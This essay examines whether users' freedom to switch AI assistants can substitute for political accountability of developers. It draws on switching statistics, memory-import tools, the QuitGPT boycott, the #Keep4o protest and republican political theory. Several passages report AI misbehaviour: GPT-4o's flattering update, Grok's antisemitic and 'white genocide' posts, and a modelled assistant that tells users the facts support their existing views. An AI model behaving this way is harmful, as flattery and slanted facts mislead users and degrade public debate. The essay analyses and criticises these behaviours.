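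The clearest sign of switching comes from people who paid for two assistants and could compare them directly. YipitData followed 2,439 people who subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By June 2026, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. These people were unusual, making up about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in YipitData's two groups, and some of them may have been joining the protest against OpenAI.

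Egan and his colleagues found that as each assistant learned to do more, customers became less likely to pay for several and more willing to replace one with another. Customers who see rival assistants as interchangeable can leave more easily, which supports the argument that competition checks developers' influence. But customers who pay for a single all-purpose assistant have fewer chances to see how another would have answered, which weakens that argument.

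### Moving a memory

Portability, the ability to carry memory, history and settings from one assistant to another, is the most direct way to lower S. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an import tool for Claude's memory. The user pastes a request written by Anthropic into her old assistant, asking for everything the assistant has stored about her or learned from past conversations. She pastes the reply into Claude's settings, and Claude turns it into memories. Google added a similar tool to Gemini later that month and also lets people upload an archive of their old chats. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users download an archive of their chats.

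The method needs no agreement between the companies, which is why it could appear so quickly, but it can lose information. Anthropic's help page says that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. Claude would therefore probably retain which programming language a user works in, but might not retain that her father is ill.

European law gives users a right to some of this data. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and can have the company send it directly to another where that is technically feasible. The right applies when the company relies on their consent or on a contract with them. 2017 guidance from European regulators extends it to data a service has observed, such as a search history, but excludes what the service has inferred. The woman's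 own messages qualify. A note that she "tends to put duty first" probably doesn't, although she can ask for a copy of it under a separate right of access. The Digital Markets Act requires more, including continuous, real-time access, but only for services the Commission has designated under it.

Some parts of an assistant can't be transferred in any format. One of KBIA's interviewees built a Spanish tutor inside ChatGPT, named it Francisco, and taught it to speak slowly and wait while he searched for a word. He could copy his instructions to a rival, but he would have to adjust the voice and pauses again, and Francisco would not sound the same. Permissions to use other services don't transfer either, nor does the old model's ability to guess what he means.

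### Whether old habits come too

An imported memory could bring the old assistant's habits with it, which would defeat part of the purpose of leaving. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by having one model begin a series of connected tasks and another finish them. The tasks involved shopping, planning trips and searching the web. When a large Qwen model took over with the full history of a much smaller one, it checked its work and mentioned the budget almost as rarely as the small model did. The small model, in turn, picked up good habits from the large model's history. In one case it copied the large model's detailed search terms and bought the right item, after buying the wrong one when working from its own history.

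Summaries carried over fewer habits than full histories did. The large model also completed more of the remaining tasks when given a summary of the small model's work (29.9%) than when given the full history (23.7%), though it still did worse than when it had handled everything itself.

Choi and colleagues did not test moral advice or consumer import tools. If their results apply here, a short list of facts, as in Claude's import, should carry over less of the old assistant's manner than an archive of old chats. The archive's effect would depend on how much of it the new assistant reads before answering.

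A list of facts can also carry a slant because the assistant she is leaving writes it. Suppose the woman has told ChatGPT that she fears for her career and that she promised her mother she would look after her father. If the list mentions only the career, the new assistant starts from the old one's emphasis. She can correct the list before she pastes it if she notices the omission, but she may not notice if a year of advice has changed what she considers worth mentioning. In that case, even an honest and complete list will lead the new assistant to serve priorities that the old one helped to form.

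### Giving up assistants altogether

Changing assistants doesn't help a user whose objection applies to all of them, such as one who finds that every major assistant undervalues loyalty. She can leave only by giving up assistants altogether. Moving to a rival costs S once, but giving up assistants costs her V, their monthly value to her, every month. She will therefore put up with a slant that all developers share as long as it costs her less than V a month, however far ahead she looks.

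Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated V for American users in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026 they asked each of about 1,900 people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers they calculated that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was about $11.40, so half of users would stop for less than the price of a subscription, while 12% of respondents refused even $500.

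These amounts were answers to a hypothetical offer, and they cover only one month. People might value a year of access at more than twelve times as much. The comparison between users is probably more reliable than the amounts. The median was about $37 higher for frequent users than for infrequent ones, so the people who receive the most advice from assistants would find it hardest to stop using them.

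People who used several assistants did not value access to AI significantly more or less than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this may be because the tools are close substitutes for the average user. If so, most people lose much less by giving up one assistant than by giving up all of them, and the argument that competition limits developers' influence depends on this. Switching would still do little for someone who objects to something the assistants have in common.

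Instead of giving them up, she can keep using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and stop asking it about her father. She then loses only the value of that advice, which the Stanford estimates don't measure separately. The advice may be worth almost nothing to a woman with a candid sister and an old friend who knows the family, and much more to someone with nobody else to ask.

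## What happened when users left or protested

Hirschman became interested in exit because of a railway that competition failed to improve. In Nigeria in the 1960s, lorries were taking freight from the state railway even on routes of 800 miles, where trains should have had the advantage. He argued that the lorries made it easier for the railway to stay bad. The customers who cared most about poor service, and who would have complained loudest without an alternative, switched first. The railway's managers could do without their money because the government covered the losses.

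An assistant's developer could end up in a similar position. Suppose that 5% of its users care about the assistant's values and make all the complaints about them. If half of them leave, the developer loses 2.5% of its users but half of those complaints. Investors can also cover a developer's losses, as the government did for the railway. OpenAI was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Transcend's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of a boycott. A company whose investors already accept losses on that scale can also survive many cancellations, although the piece treats the losses as a weakness.

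Research on other industries supports the idea that competition can weaken voice. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) found considerable support in data on local telephone service for Hirschman's conjecture that customers complain less when they can go elsewhere. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) argues that customers have reason to complain when a firm values their future business enough to respond, which is more likely in a concentrated market. It tested this on tweets to major US airlines. If the market for AI assistants works similarly, OpenAI should receive more complaints than its smaller rivals, and might receive fewer as those rivals grow.

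Exit can also fail without a subsidy, if rivals share the same fault. Suppose two assistants have 100 million users each and both undervalue loyalty. Over a year, 20% of each assistant's users switch to the other for that reason. Each developer loses 20 million users and gains 20 million, so its total doesn't change and it learns nothing. The 40 million people who switched get much the same advice as before.

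If the assistants differ in size, the totals change, but in a misleading way. If one had 500 million users and the other 100 million, and the same 20% of each switched, the larger would fall to 420 million and the smaller would rise to 180 million, even though both had the same fault. The smaller assistant's developer might well conclude that people preferred its values.

A developer can avoid this mistake by counting departures separately from arrivals and asking people why they left.

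### The QuitGPT campaign

When Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore, cancelled his ChatGPT subscription in early 2026, OpenAI asked him why in a survey. He answered, "Don't support the fascist regime," which left out part of his reason for leaving. He had already grown frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and its meandering answers, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which retells reporting by MIT Technology Review.

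Stephen was referring to donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Each had given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump, and together they supplied almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025. Brockman said the money was connected to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, according to ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?*. In late January 2026, dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties launched QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The organizers also objected that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was using OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants.

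The campaign's figures are hard to interpret because they count different things. In February, more than 17,000 people had said on its website that they had cancelled or would cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, while Futurism reported that the campaign claimed over 700,000 supporters. The organisers later told the non-profit Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and a petition. The introduction to that interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, describes this as over four million people mobilised to cancel subscriptions, but the organisers themselves estimated that they had caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify that estimate, which would be about 0.4% of OpenAI's roughly 50 million subscribers. At $20 each, those cancellations would cost the company $4 million a month.

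The second grievance was much bigger news. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said contained similar limits. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the following days.

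| What Sensor Tower measured in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February, against the day before | +295% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February, against the day before | +775% |
| Claude downloads, 28 February, against the day before | +51% |
| ChatGPT's daily users, early March, against a week earlier | −2% |

The organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%. Uninstalls roughly quadrupled that Saturday even by Sensor Tower's lower figure, yet ChatGPT lost few of its daily users. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so four times as many can still be a small share of its users. Some people who deleted the app could also have carried on using ChatGPT in a browser.

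Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store on 28 February and, two days later, had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But most of its climb from 124th place on 28 January had happened by 22 February, and Anthropic had advertised it during the Super Bowl that month. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large, so if Claude had doubled its audience by taking users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 1.7% of its users.

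### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced new wording for the agreement on Monday 2 March, three days after the original announcement. The new wording bars the military from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the earlier version mentioned only "private information", which would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from data brokers available. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

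It is unclear how much this changed in practice. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* recounts that before the revision, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement already ruled out analysing bulk data bought from brokers. If he was right, the new wording clarified an existing limit. Outsiders had little way to check, because OpenAI offered no proof that the contract contained the limits it described, according to The Intercept (2026).

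User departures may have caused the revision, since the timing fits and OpenAI could have seen the uninstalls and angry reviews over the weekend. But critics, journalists and some OpenAI staff were also pressuring the company over the same days. Altman wrote to employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios attributes the revision to the backlash over surveillance and doesn't mention lost users.

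The content of the revision suggests that criticism shaped it more than departures did. OpenAI couldn't have learned from uninstalls that its contract failed to mention commercially purchased data, but critics were making detailed arguments about what kinds of surveillance the law allows. Departures may have made OpenAI act faster, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

OpenAI kept the contract, and the organisers continued the boycott. They told Psst.org that they would stop only after OpenAI's executives committed to ending donations to Trump and the technology industry's political funds, and after OpenAI refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that in June the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT.

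The campaign's demands were about OpenAI's conduct as a company, so meeting all of them would not have changed what ChatGPT said to, for example, someone deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father.

### Other explanations for ChatGPT's losses

According to Statcounter, Claude's share of the clicks that AI assistants send to other websites rose from 0.92% in January to 1.37% in February and 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April. The February figure comes from WrittenlyHub's *Gemini Overtakes Perplexity in AI Referrals as Claude Surges*. Claude's share reached 3.6% in one week of March. The steepest rise came straight after the Pentagon dispute, so the dispute is a likely cause. Aodhan Cullen, Statcounter's chief executive, treats the episode as a case study in how news drives adoption and told TechRadar that some pullback was expected.

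The boycott is a weaker explanation for ChatGPT's record low in April. ChatGPT lost 1.3 percentage points that month, but Claude also lost a quarter of a point. Perplexity gained about 0.7 points, Copilot 0.6 and Gemini 0.4. Claude was the obvious choice for anyone angry about the Pentagon agreement, though people leaving in protest could have chosen any of the others.

Longer-term data weaken the case further. ChatGPT's share of visits to assistants' websites fell from 75.7% to 61.7% in the year to February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Almost all of this shift happened before the Pentagon agreement, and much of it before QuitGPT existed. Fortune (2026) reported that visits to Gemini rose 28% and visits to ChatGPT fell almost 6% in December 2025, shortly after Google released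 Gemini 3. Cullen credits Gemini's growth to Google's decision to build it into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software.

One comparison does suggest that the boycott reduced ChatGPT's use. Its share of web visits fell by an average of just over one percentage point a month in the year to February, then by about four points a month over the next two months, to 53.7% in April. The faster decline is consistent with users leaving over the Pentagon agreement, but also with BrightEdge's observation that people were switching to whichever assistant had the most advanced model that spring. Complaints about GPT-5.2's performance had circulated alongside the political ones since at least February.

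Claude's later growth is even harder to credit to the boycott. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports that Claude had 11.7% of web visits in October 2026, and that its visits had risen 24% in a single month. The protest may have introduced Claude to some people who stayed because they liked it, but such a steep rise eight months later probably has a more recent cause. The boycott is therefore a good explanation for Claude's sudden jump in late February and March, but it probably doesn't explain most of the change in market shares over the whole period.

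### The protest to keep GPT-4o

Some ChatGPT users had already protested in August 2025, for almost the opposite reason. They wanted to keep using GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed for most users on 6–7 August when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Petitions and angry posts appeared within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

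*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One person had named their assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others said it had helped them through anxiety and depression.

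Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure was 51.6% among posts that described the change in openly coercive terms, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. These are correlations in what people wrote, so they don't show that losing the choice turned disappointment into protest.

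Lai explains the protest with Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. A person who believes that her companion exists only in GPT-4o can't take it to Google, because whatever she sets up there will be somebody else. Without the option of exit, she can only try to persuade OpenAI to change course. This would explain why the posts contain many demands and accusations but relatively few accounts of moving to another assistant.

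The sample may exaggerate that pattern, though. People who had quietly left for Gemini or Claude had little reason to post under a hashtag that asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The nine days Lai studied were also too short for many people to try a rival and settle there. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they represent the protesters better than ChatGPT's users in general.

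The protest led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days, a clearer concession than anything QuitGPT won, although OpenAI may also have been worried that paying users would cancel. About six months later, on 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

That percentage makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was, because most users had no access to GPT-4o. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the nearly 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week, that would be about 900,000 people, or 1.8% of its subscribers. This was still a small enough minority that OpenAI could disappoint them without much risk to its business. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had shaped its newer models' personality, so the protest may have had a more lasting effect on users who took no part in it.

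It is less clear whether that effect was good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so heavily. Many of the protesters valued the model because it was warm and didn't judge them, which can comfort a lonely person but can also make someone in a family quarrel more certain that he is right. OpenAI learned from the protest what these users wanted, and would have learned the same thing if they had left, but it could not have learned either way whether GPT-4o was good for them.

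### Grok, and departures over advice

Neither protest was about the values in an assistant's advice on everyday questions. The objections to Grok in 2025 come closer, because they were about what the assistant itself said. It brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and later praised Hitler. xAI deleted the antisemitic posts and apologised within days. As with OpenAI's contract, public criticism preceded the response and is enough to explain it.

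Grok grew over the same period. Its share of the assistant app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to early 2026, according to Fortune, although its share of web visits was only 3.4% in February. The app share reached this level, its highest yet, weeks after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexualised deepfakes. So if users left because of what Grok said or produced, new ones more than replaced them.

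Users may have left despite that growth. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts about Hitler, and people who came for a more capable model could have offset those who left in disgust. Some of the new users may even have liked Grok's politics. A total doesn't distinguish between these groups, just as it didn't in the example of the two developers that exchanged 20 million users.

Departures over less publicized issues would be even harder to detect. If a woman stops using ChatGPT because its advice about her father seemed cold, OpenAI sees one more inactive account. She may never have put her objection into words, and she is unlikely to find an online protest about it. Such departures could be common but unrecorded, or they could be very rare because people are content with the advice or don't notice its slant. The lack of visible protest fits all of these possibilities, so it is weak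 evidence that assistants' values suit their users.

This matters because the strong conclusion depends on this kind of departure. QuitGPT's organisers cite the historian Rutger Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. A $25 million donation suits a boycott because it is easy to explain and nobody disputes that it happened. It would be much harder to organise a boycott around an assistant's habit of mentioning the pension before the father. Even with a clear grievance, celebrity support and a first post that drew 20 million views, QuitGPT's organisers claimed to have persuaded only about one subscriber in 250 to cancel.

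## Whether consumer choice can stand in for political accountability

Suppose the obstacles to leaving an assistant disappeared. The woman deciding whether to give up her job for her father could see how the values of twenty capable assistants differed, choose one, and move her history to another in a minute. Developers would find out why people left and respond. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object that a company advising hundreds of millions of people should answer to the public, as a government does. The strength of that objection depends on what public accountability involves and how much of it consumer choice already provides.

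### What accountability consists of

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. Accountability requires information and sanctions, but it also requires both sides to recognise the standards and accept that one side may use power and the other may judge its use.

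Political accountability also requires that the people subject to the power judge its use, and that they take part as equals. The table compares a developer whose users can leave with a town council that decides how much help to give people caring for elderly parents.

| Part of accountability | What residents have | What the freedom to leave gives users |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | They elect councillors to an office with defined powers | Each user accepts the service for herself |
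| Reasons | Councillors must explain decisions in public | Whatever explanation helps to keep customers |
| Contestation | They can appeal or sue without moving out of the town | More weight for a complaint, but no right to an answer |
| Sanction | They can vote councillors out | They can take their custom elsewhere |
| Equal say | One vote each | Influence in proportion to what each is worth to the developer |
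| Cover for non-users | Residents who need no help still vote | None |

Exit works best as a sanction, because users can leave on any day, while a council's voters may have to wait four years for an election. It works less well as authorisation, because users can accept an assistant's advice only for themselves. When a woman takes an assistant's advice about her father's care, that advice may settle who looks after him, even though he has not agreed to it.

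Contestation matters partly because it conveys information. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating dissent as the kind of feedback particular to modern democracies. Dissenters tell those in charge that a rule is wrong and needs changing, which customers often don't do when they leave.

Consumer choice can give people very unequal influence over a developer. Suppose a free user brings in $1 a month from advertising, and a company pays $25 a month for each of 10,000 staff accounts. Losing the company would cost the developer $250,000 a month, as much as losing 250,000 free users. The person who signs the company's contract would therefore have as much influence over the developer as all of those users combined.

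Real councils also fall short of the standards in the middle column. Few residents read the council's reasons, and some people affected by its decisions can't vote. Grant and Keohane quote the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's complaint that critics compare the European Union with an ideal democracy rather than with existing ones. A fair comparison between markets and governments includes the faults of both.

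### The market as one mechanism among seven

Grant and Keohane count the market as one of seven ways of holding the powerful to account in world politics. The others work through superiors within an organisation, outside supervisors, funders, courts, peers and public reputation. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* notes that democratic societies use several mechanisms that aren't themselves democratic. So the competition argument can't be dismissed merely because consumer choice isn't an election.

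Grant and Keohane describe market accountability as accountability to investors and consumers. Investors can withhold money or demand a higher return, and consumers can refuse to buy, including when they object to a company's conduct. Activists who criticised Nike over sweatshops in the 1990s appealed to a standard of fairness that many customers shared, though Nike had not necessarily broken any law. The QuitGPT campaign tried something similar with OpenAI.

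Grant and Keohane point out that shareholders have little reason to object when a company gains at outsiders' expense. Customers may be content too. If a man's AI assistant takes his side in a quarrel with his sister, she can't withhold a purchase in response, because she isn't the customer.

They also distinguish accountability from restraint. European states under the old balance of power restrained one another by threatening war, but they didn't answer to one another under any agreed standard. Two developers that each moderate their slant for fear of losing users to the other may be in much the same position. That is enough for someone who wants only to limit abuse, but not for someone who thinks users are entitled to have developers answer to them.

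### The case for leaving

Robert Nozick gave an ambitious defence of exit in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single community to be the best one for all of them. He proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community, strict or permissive, and try to attract members, but nobody may force others to join or stay. Communities that serve people badly will lose them. A community may impose rules that a state couldn't justify imposing on everybody, because its members chose it over the alternatives.

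Assistants fit this picture quite well. A Catholic assistant could start from what children owe their parents and another from self-fulfilment, and neither would need the whole country's approval. Nozick saw some of the difficulties. He wanted a central authority to protect the right to leave, and thought that children must somehow learn what other communities offer. He also acknowledged that real communities affect their neighbours. This matters more for assistants because their users live in the same towns and families and vote in the same elections.

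In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas sets a less demanding standard. He describes a society of separate authorities that tolerate one another, each legitimate as long as its subjects may leave, even if it is illiberal and leaving is difficult. On this view, a user who would have to rebuild an assistant's memory elsewhere is still free to leave. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin replied that a right to leave is of little use to a girl whose community has denied her schooling and taught her that no other life is open to her. An assistant has nothing like that hold over an adult, but a milder form of the objection applies to a user whose assistant has gradually changed what she would consider a reason to leave.

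Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, compares voting at the ballot box with moving elsewhere, which he calls foot voting. In *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), he argues that voters have little reason to study politics because one vote almost never decides anything. A well-known estimate puts an American's average chance of deciding a presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. If the better candidate were worth $10,000 to a voter, she could expect to gain about a sixtieth of a cent by voting correctly. If a better AI assistant were worth $5 a month to her, choosing correctly would bring her $60 a year with certainty, enough to justify an evening's research. Somin also gives the example of Black Americans who migrated out of the segregated South. Many had little schooling and could not vote, but they learned enough about conditions elsewhere to leave.

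One reply to Somin is that many voters care about other people. If the woman thought the better candidate would bring each of 300 million Americans a benefit of $100, and cared about them as much as herself, the expected benefit of her vote would be $500. Somin can answer that surveys repeatedly find voters poorly informed anyway. A more serious difficulty is that her choice of assistant determines only what she hears. If she objects that assistants are gradually teaching the whole country to leave the care of old people to paid carers, switching assistants would affect that about as little as one vote affects an election. Somin's argument gives her a reason to choose carefully for herself, but no more reason than a voter has to consider everyone else.

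### Whether competition removes domination

Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) defines freedom as the absence of domination. In Philip Pettit's definition, one person dominates another if he can interfere in some of her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies this idea to advertising and social media algorithms, where users have few ways to hold the companies to account. It quotes Pettit's image of freedom as requiring open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less as he pleases.

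Someone who thinks this way can object even to an assistant that has only ever given good advice, because its users depend on the developer's goodwill. The developer can rewrite the assistant's instructions overnight, as xAI did with Grok.

Robert S. Taylor accepts Pettit's ideal but thinks republicans have underrated markets as a way to reach it. Pettit gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and asks him not to return it without a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate him, because he is following the drinker's own instructions. In *Exit Left* (2017), Taylor replaces the friend with many competing key-keepers. The drinker would then hardly need to give instructions, because he could pick the service that suited him and, as the keepers would know, drop any keeper who was careless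 or high-handed.

*Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) makes an economic argument that competition restrains arbitrary power, as the rule of law does, and in the limit removes it altogether. When one copper company dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana, its workers had almost nowhere else to go and were exposed to the whims of its managers. Where there are many employers, workers can leave a manager who abuses them. Applied to AI assistants, the argument would be that a developer with enough rivals has no power over its users' values, because they would leave as soon as it tried to exert any.

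How well consumer choice can stand in for political accountability depends on what "with impunity" covers. As switching gets easier, a developer has less room to depart from what users want without losing them, so Taylor's reply to Pettit gets stronger. But however easy it is to leave, the developer can still act with impunity in ways users don't notice. And if all twenty assistants undervalue loyalty, users can't get one that gives it proper weight by switching.

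Taylor argues that exit restrains power only if the law allows it, people can afford it, and the abuser loses something when they leave. Making exit slightly easier can leave vulnerable people worse off. Suppose an assistant has ten confident users, who make all the complaints and would spend up to $50 to leave, and ninety isolated users, who would spend up to $5. If leaving costs $100, everyone stays and the ten complain on everyone's behalf. If it costs $20, the ten leave and the ninety lose their advocates. Everyone can leave, or threaten to, only if it costs less than $5. Taylor concludes that governments should make exit much cheaper, especially for those who find it hardest.

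Nien-hê Hsieh, another republican whom Taylor discusses, thinks that workers also need a right to contest decisions without quitting, since they always lose something by quitting. The woman might say the same about an assistant that manages much of her life. Taylor answers that somebody has to enforce such a right, and the officials who enforce it can abuse their discretion. He admits that his own preferred policies, such as antitrust enforcement, also give officials discretion. So the disagreement is partly practical, about whether private or official power does more damage in a given case.

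### Consumers and citizens

Cass Sunstein objects to treating people only as consumers. In *Republic.com* (2001), he contrasts consumer sovereignty, under which people get what they choose to buy, with political sovereignty, under which citizens give one another reasons and sometimes change their minds. The same person may want different things in each role. Someone who watches comedies every evening may still vote for public funding for serious news because she wants to live in a country that has it.

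A defender of markets can reply that voting requires almost no sacrifice from her, while how she spends her evenings shows what she is willing to give time to, but both preferences can be sincere. Suppose a town of 10,000 people must decide whether to close its care home, and each resident consults one of two assistants. A candid assistant gives the main evidence on both sides. A flattering assistant tells each resident that the facts support what he or she already thinks, which gives that resident 2 points of satisfaction. Each resident who uses the candid assistant improves the town's debate slightly, because neighbours can argue with someone who accepts the same facts, and this improvement is worth 0.001 points to every resident. The table shows what one resident gets.

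| Her choice | Everyone else chooses candid | Everyone else chooses flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 10.000 | 0.001 |
| Flattering | 11.999 | 2.000 |

Each user gains by choosing the flattering assistant, whatever the others do. So everyone chooses it and gets 2 points, when they would each have had 10 if everyone had chosen the candid one. No one has made a mistake, and the candid assistant has no customers even though it is free and easy to switch to.

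More generally, let f be the private pleasure of flattery, b the benefit that one candid user brings to each resident, and N the number of residents. Each person chooses flattery if f is greater than b, but they are all worse off than if everyone had chosen candor if f is less than Nb. Both conditions hold when f is between b and Nb, a range that widens as N grows. In a town of 10,000 where b is 0.001, the range is 0.001 to 10.

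A resident who regrets the result can't fix it by leaving the flattering assistant, because she would give up 2 points to gain 0.001. A vote could fix it if the town were able to require every assistant to mention the main evidence against a user's view on local ballot questions. Each resident would gain 8 points from such a rule. She can choose the flattering assistant and still vote for the rule without contradicting herself, because the vote changes what everybody does.

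The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured b. The best evidence that flattery attracts users comes from private quarrels. Democracies also survived long periods in which most newspapers were fiercely partisan. Some people prefer candour for its own sake. If 3,000 residents did, everybody would get 3 points from the debate and flattered residents would get 5 in total, so the loss would be smaller.

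Under this rule, somebody must decide what the main evidence is, and a council that wants to sell the care home's land has a strong incentive to choose evidence that favours the sale. This is less of a problem because the town needs to share only the facts. Two assistants could report the same running costs and waiting list and still disagree about what a town owes its old people, so residents could argue from the same facts while the assistants keep the variety of values that the argument for competition depends on.

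Telling people to choose their assistants more responsibly may also make a common rule less likely. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that debates about individual behaviour crowd out debates about regulation, because the public has limited attention. Their evidence comes mainly from arguments about climate change. QuitGPT suggests that consumer action and political debate can go together, since its organisers used a boycott to draw attention to a political grievance.

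### Small effects and great power

Seth Lazar's argument about power applies even if every user is satisfied. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. When a few people hold this power, modest effects on each individual can add up to a great deal. His main example is COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending and informs decisions about holding people before trial in parts of the United States. Previously, no individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Now the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

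Lazar doesn't rely on Pettit's idea of freedom. He thinks such power isn't always wrong, but he argues that those who govern must meet a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether they are being governed legitimately and by someone with the authority to do so. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected. Exit can't satisfy this requirement. A million users may be content without having received an explanation, and the woman's father can't exit because he has never used an assistant.

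It is less clear that an assistant governs anyone. Lazar defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A developer comes close to this when it decides which requests its assistant will refuse. But when the assistant mentions the pension before the father, it enforces nothing, and the woman can ignore it. Novelists and churches also shape the values of millions, and few people think a church has to justify its sermons to atheists.

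A sermon is public, though, so atheists can read it and answer it. Assistants advise users in private conversations that differ from one user to the next, and only the developer can see the overall pattern. This supports a duty for developers that is narrower than the one governments have. A developer could publish its rules and tests of which views its assistant favors, and explain important changes, without asking the public to approve each one.

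Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books on technology and power, finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Power is moving from governments to companies, and most states outside the European Union hesitate to pass new laws because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. The mismatch is greater for users. The woman has a strong interest in what assistants teach people about ageing parents but almost no leverage, since her departure would cost OpenAI at most $20 a month. Users gain leverage by acting together, which usually means organising and complaining as well as leaving. But Chesterman's account also gives reason to doubt that governments can be relied on, because a state that won't regulate offers its citizens little accountability either.

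### When the state chooses the values

States that intervene may be more dangerous than the companies. China already requires assistants to uphold official values, and the US government has used its purchasing power to favour assistants that fit its own idea of neutrality. A user who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to another assistant in a minute, but would have to emigrate to escape values that a government had imposed on every assistant in the country.

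Taylor (2024), in *Commercial Republicanism*, distinguishes the domination of citizens by the state from their domination by one another. He describes a tradition, going back to Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant, that expects a well-structured commercial society to reduce both. Competition protects minorities in particular better than elections do. If 60% of voters want assistants to put careers before parents and the law requires it, the other 40% lose everywhere despite having had an equal say. In a market, they might find at least one assistant that fits their views.

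Others think that public control could avoid this danger if it worked like a constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) starts from Anthropic's practice of training Claude on written principles. Abiri welcomes the transparency because people can read the principles and argue about them, but he objects that a company that writes them alone is asking the public to trust it with political choices. He adds that even when the principles are clear, the reasoning behind a particular answer remains obscure. He proposes that citizens draft the principles through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require, or strongly encourage, developers to train every leading model in the jurisdiction on them.

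Abiri calls this a thought experiment. It would supply much of what exit lacks, including reasons, a more equal say and a voice for people who never use an assistant. It would also give every assistant in a country the same principles, so a user who disliked them would gain little by switching. How far rival assistants could still differ depends on what the public document covers. If it only required assistants to disclose sponsorship and admit when reasonable people disagree, rivals could still give different advice about family and career, but they could not if it ranked family duty against self-fulfilment.

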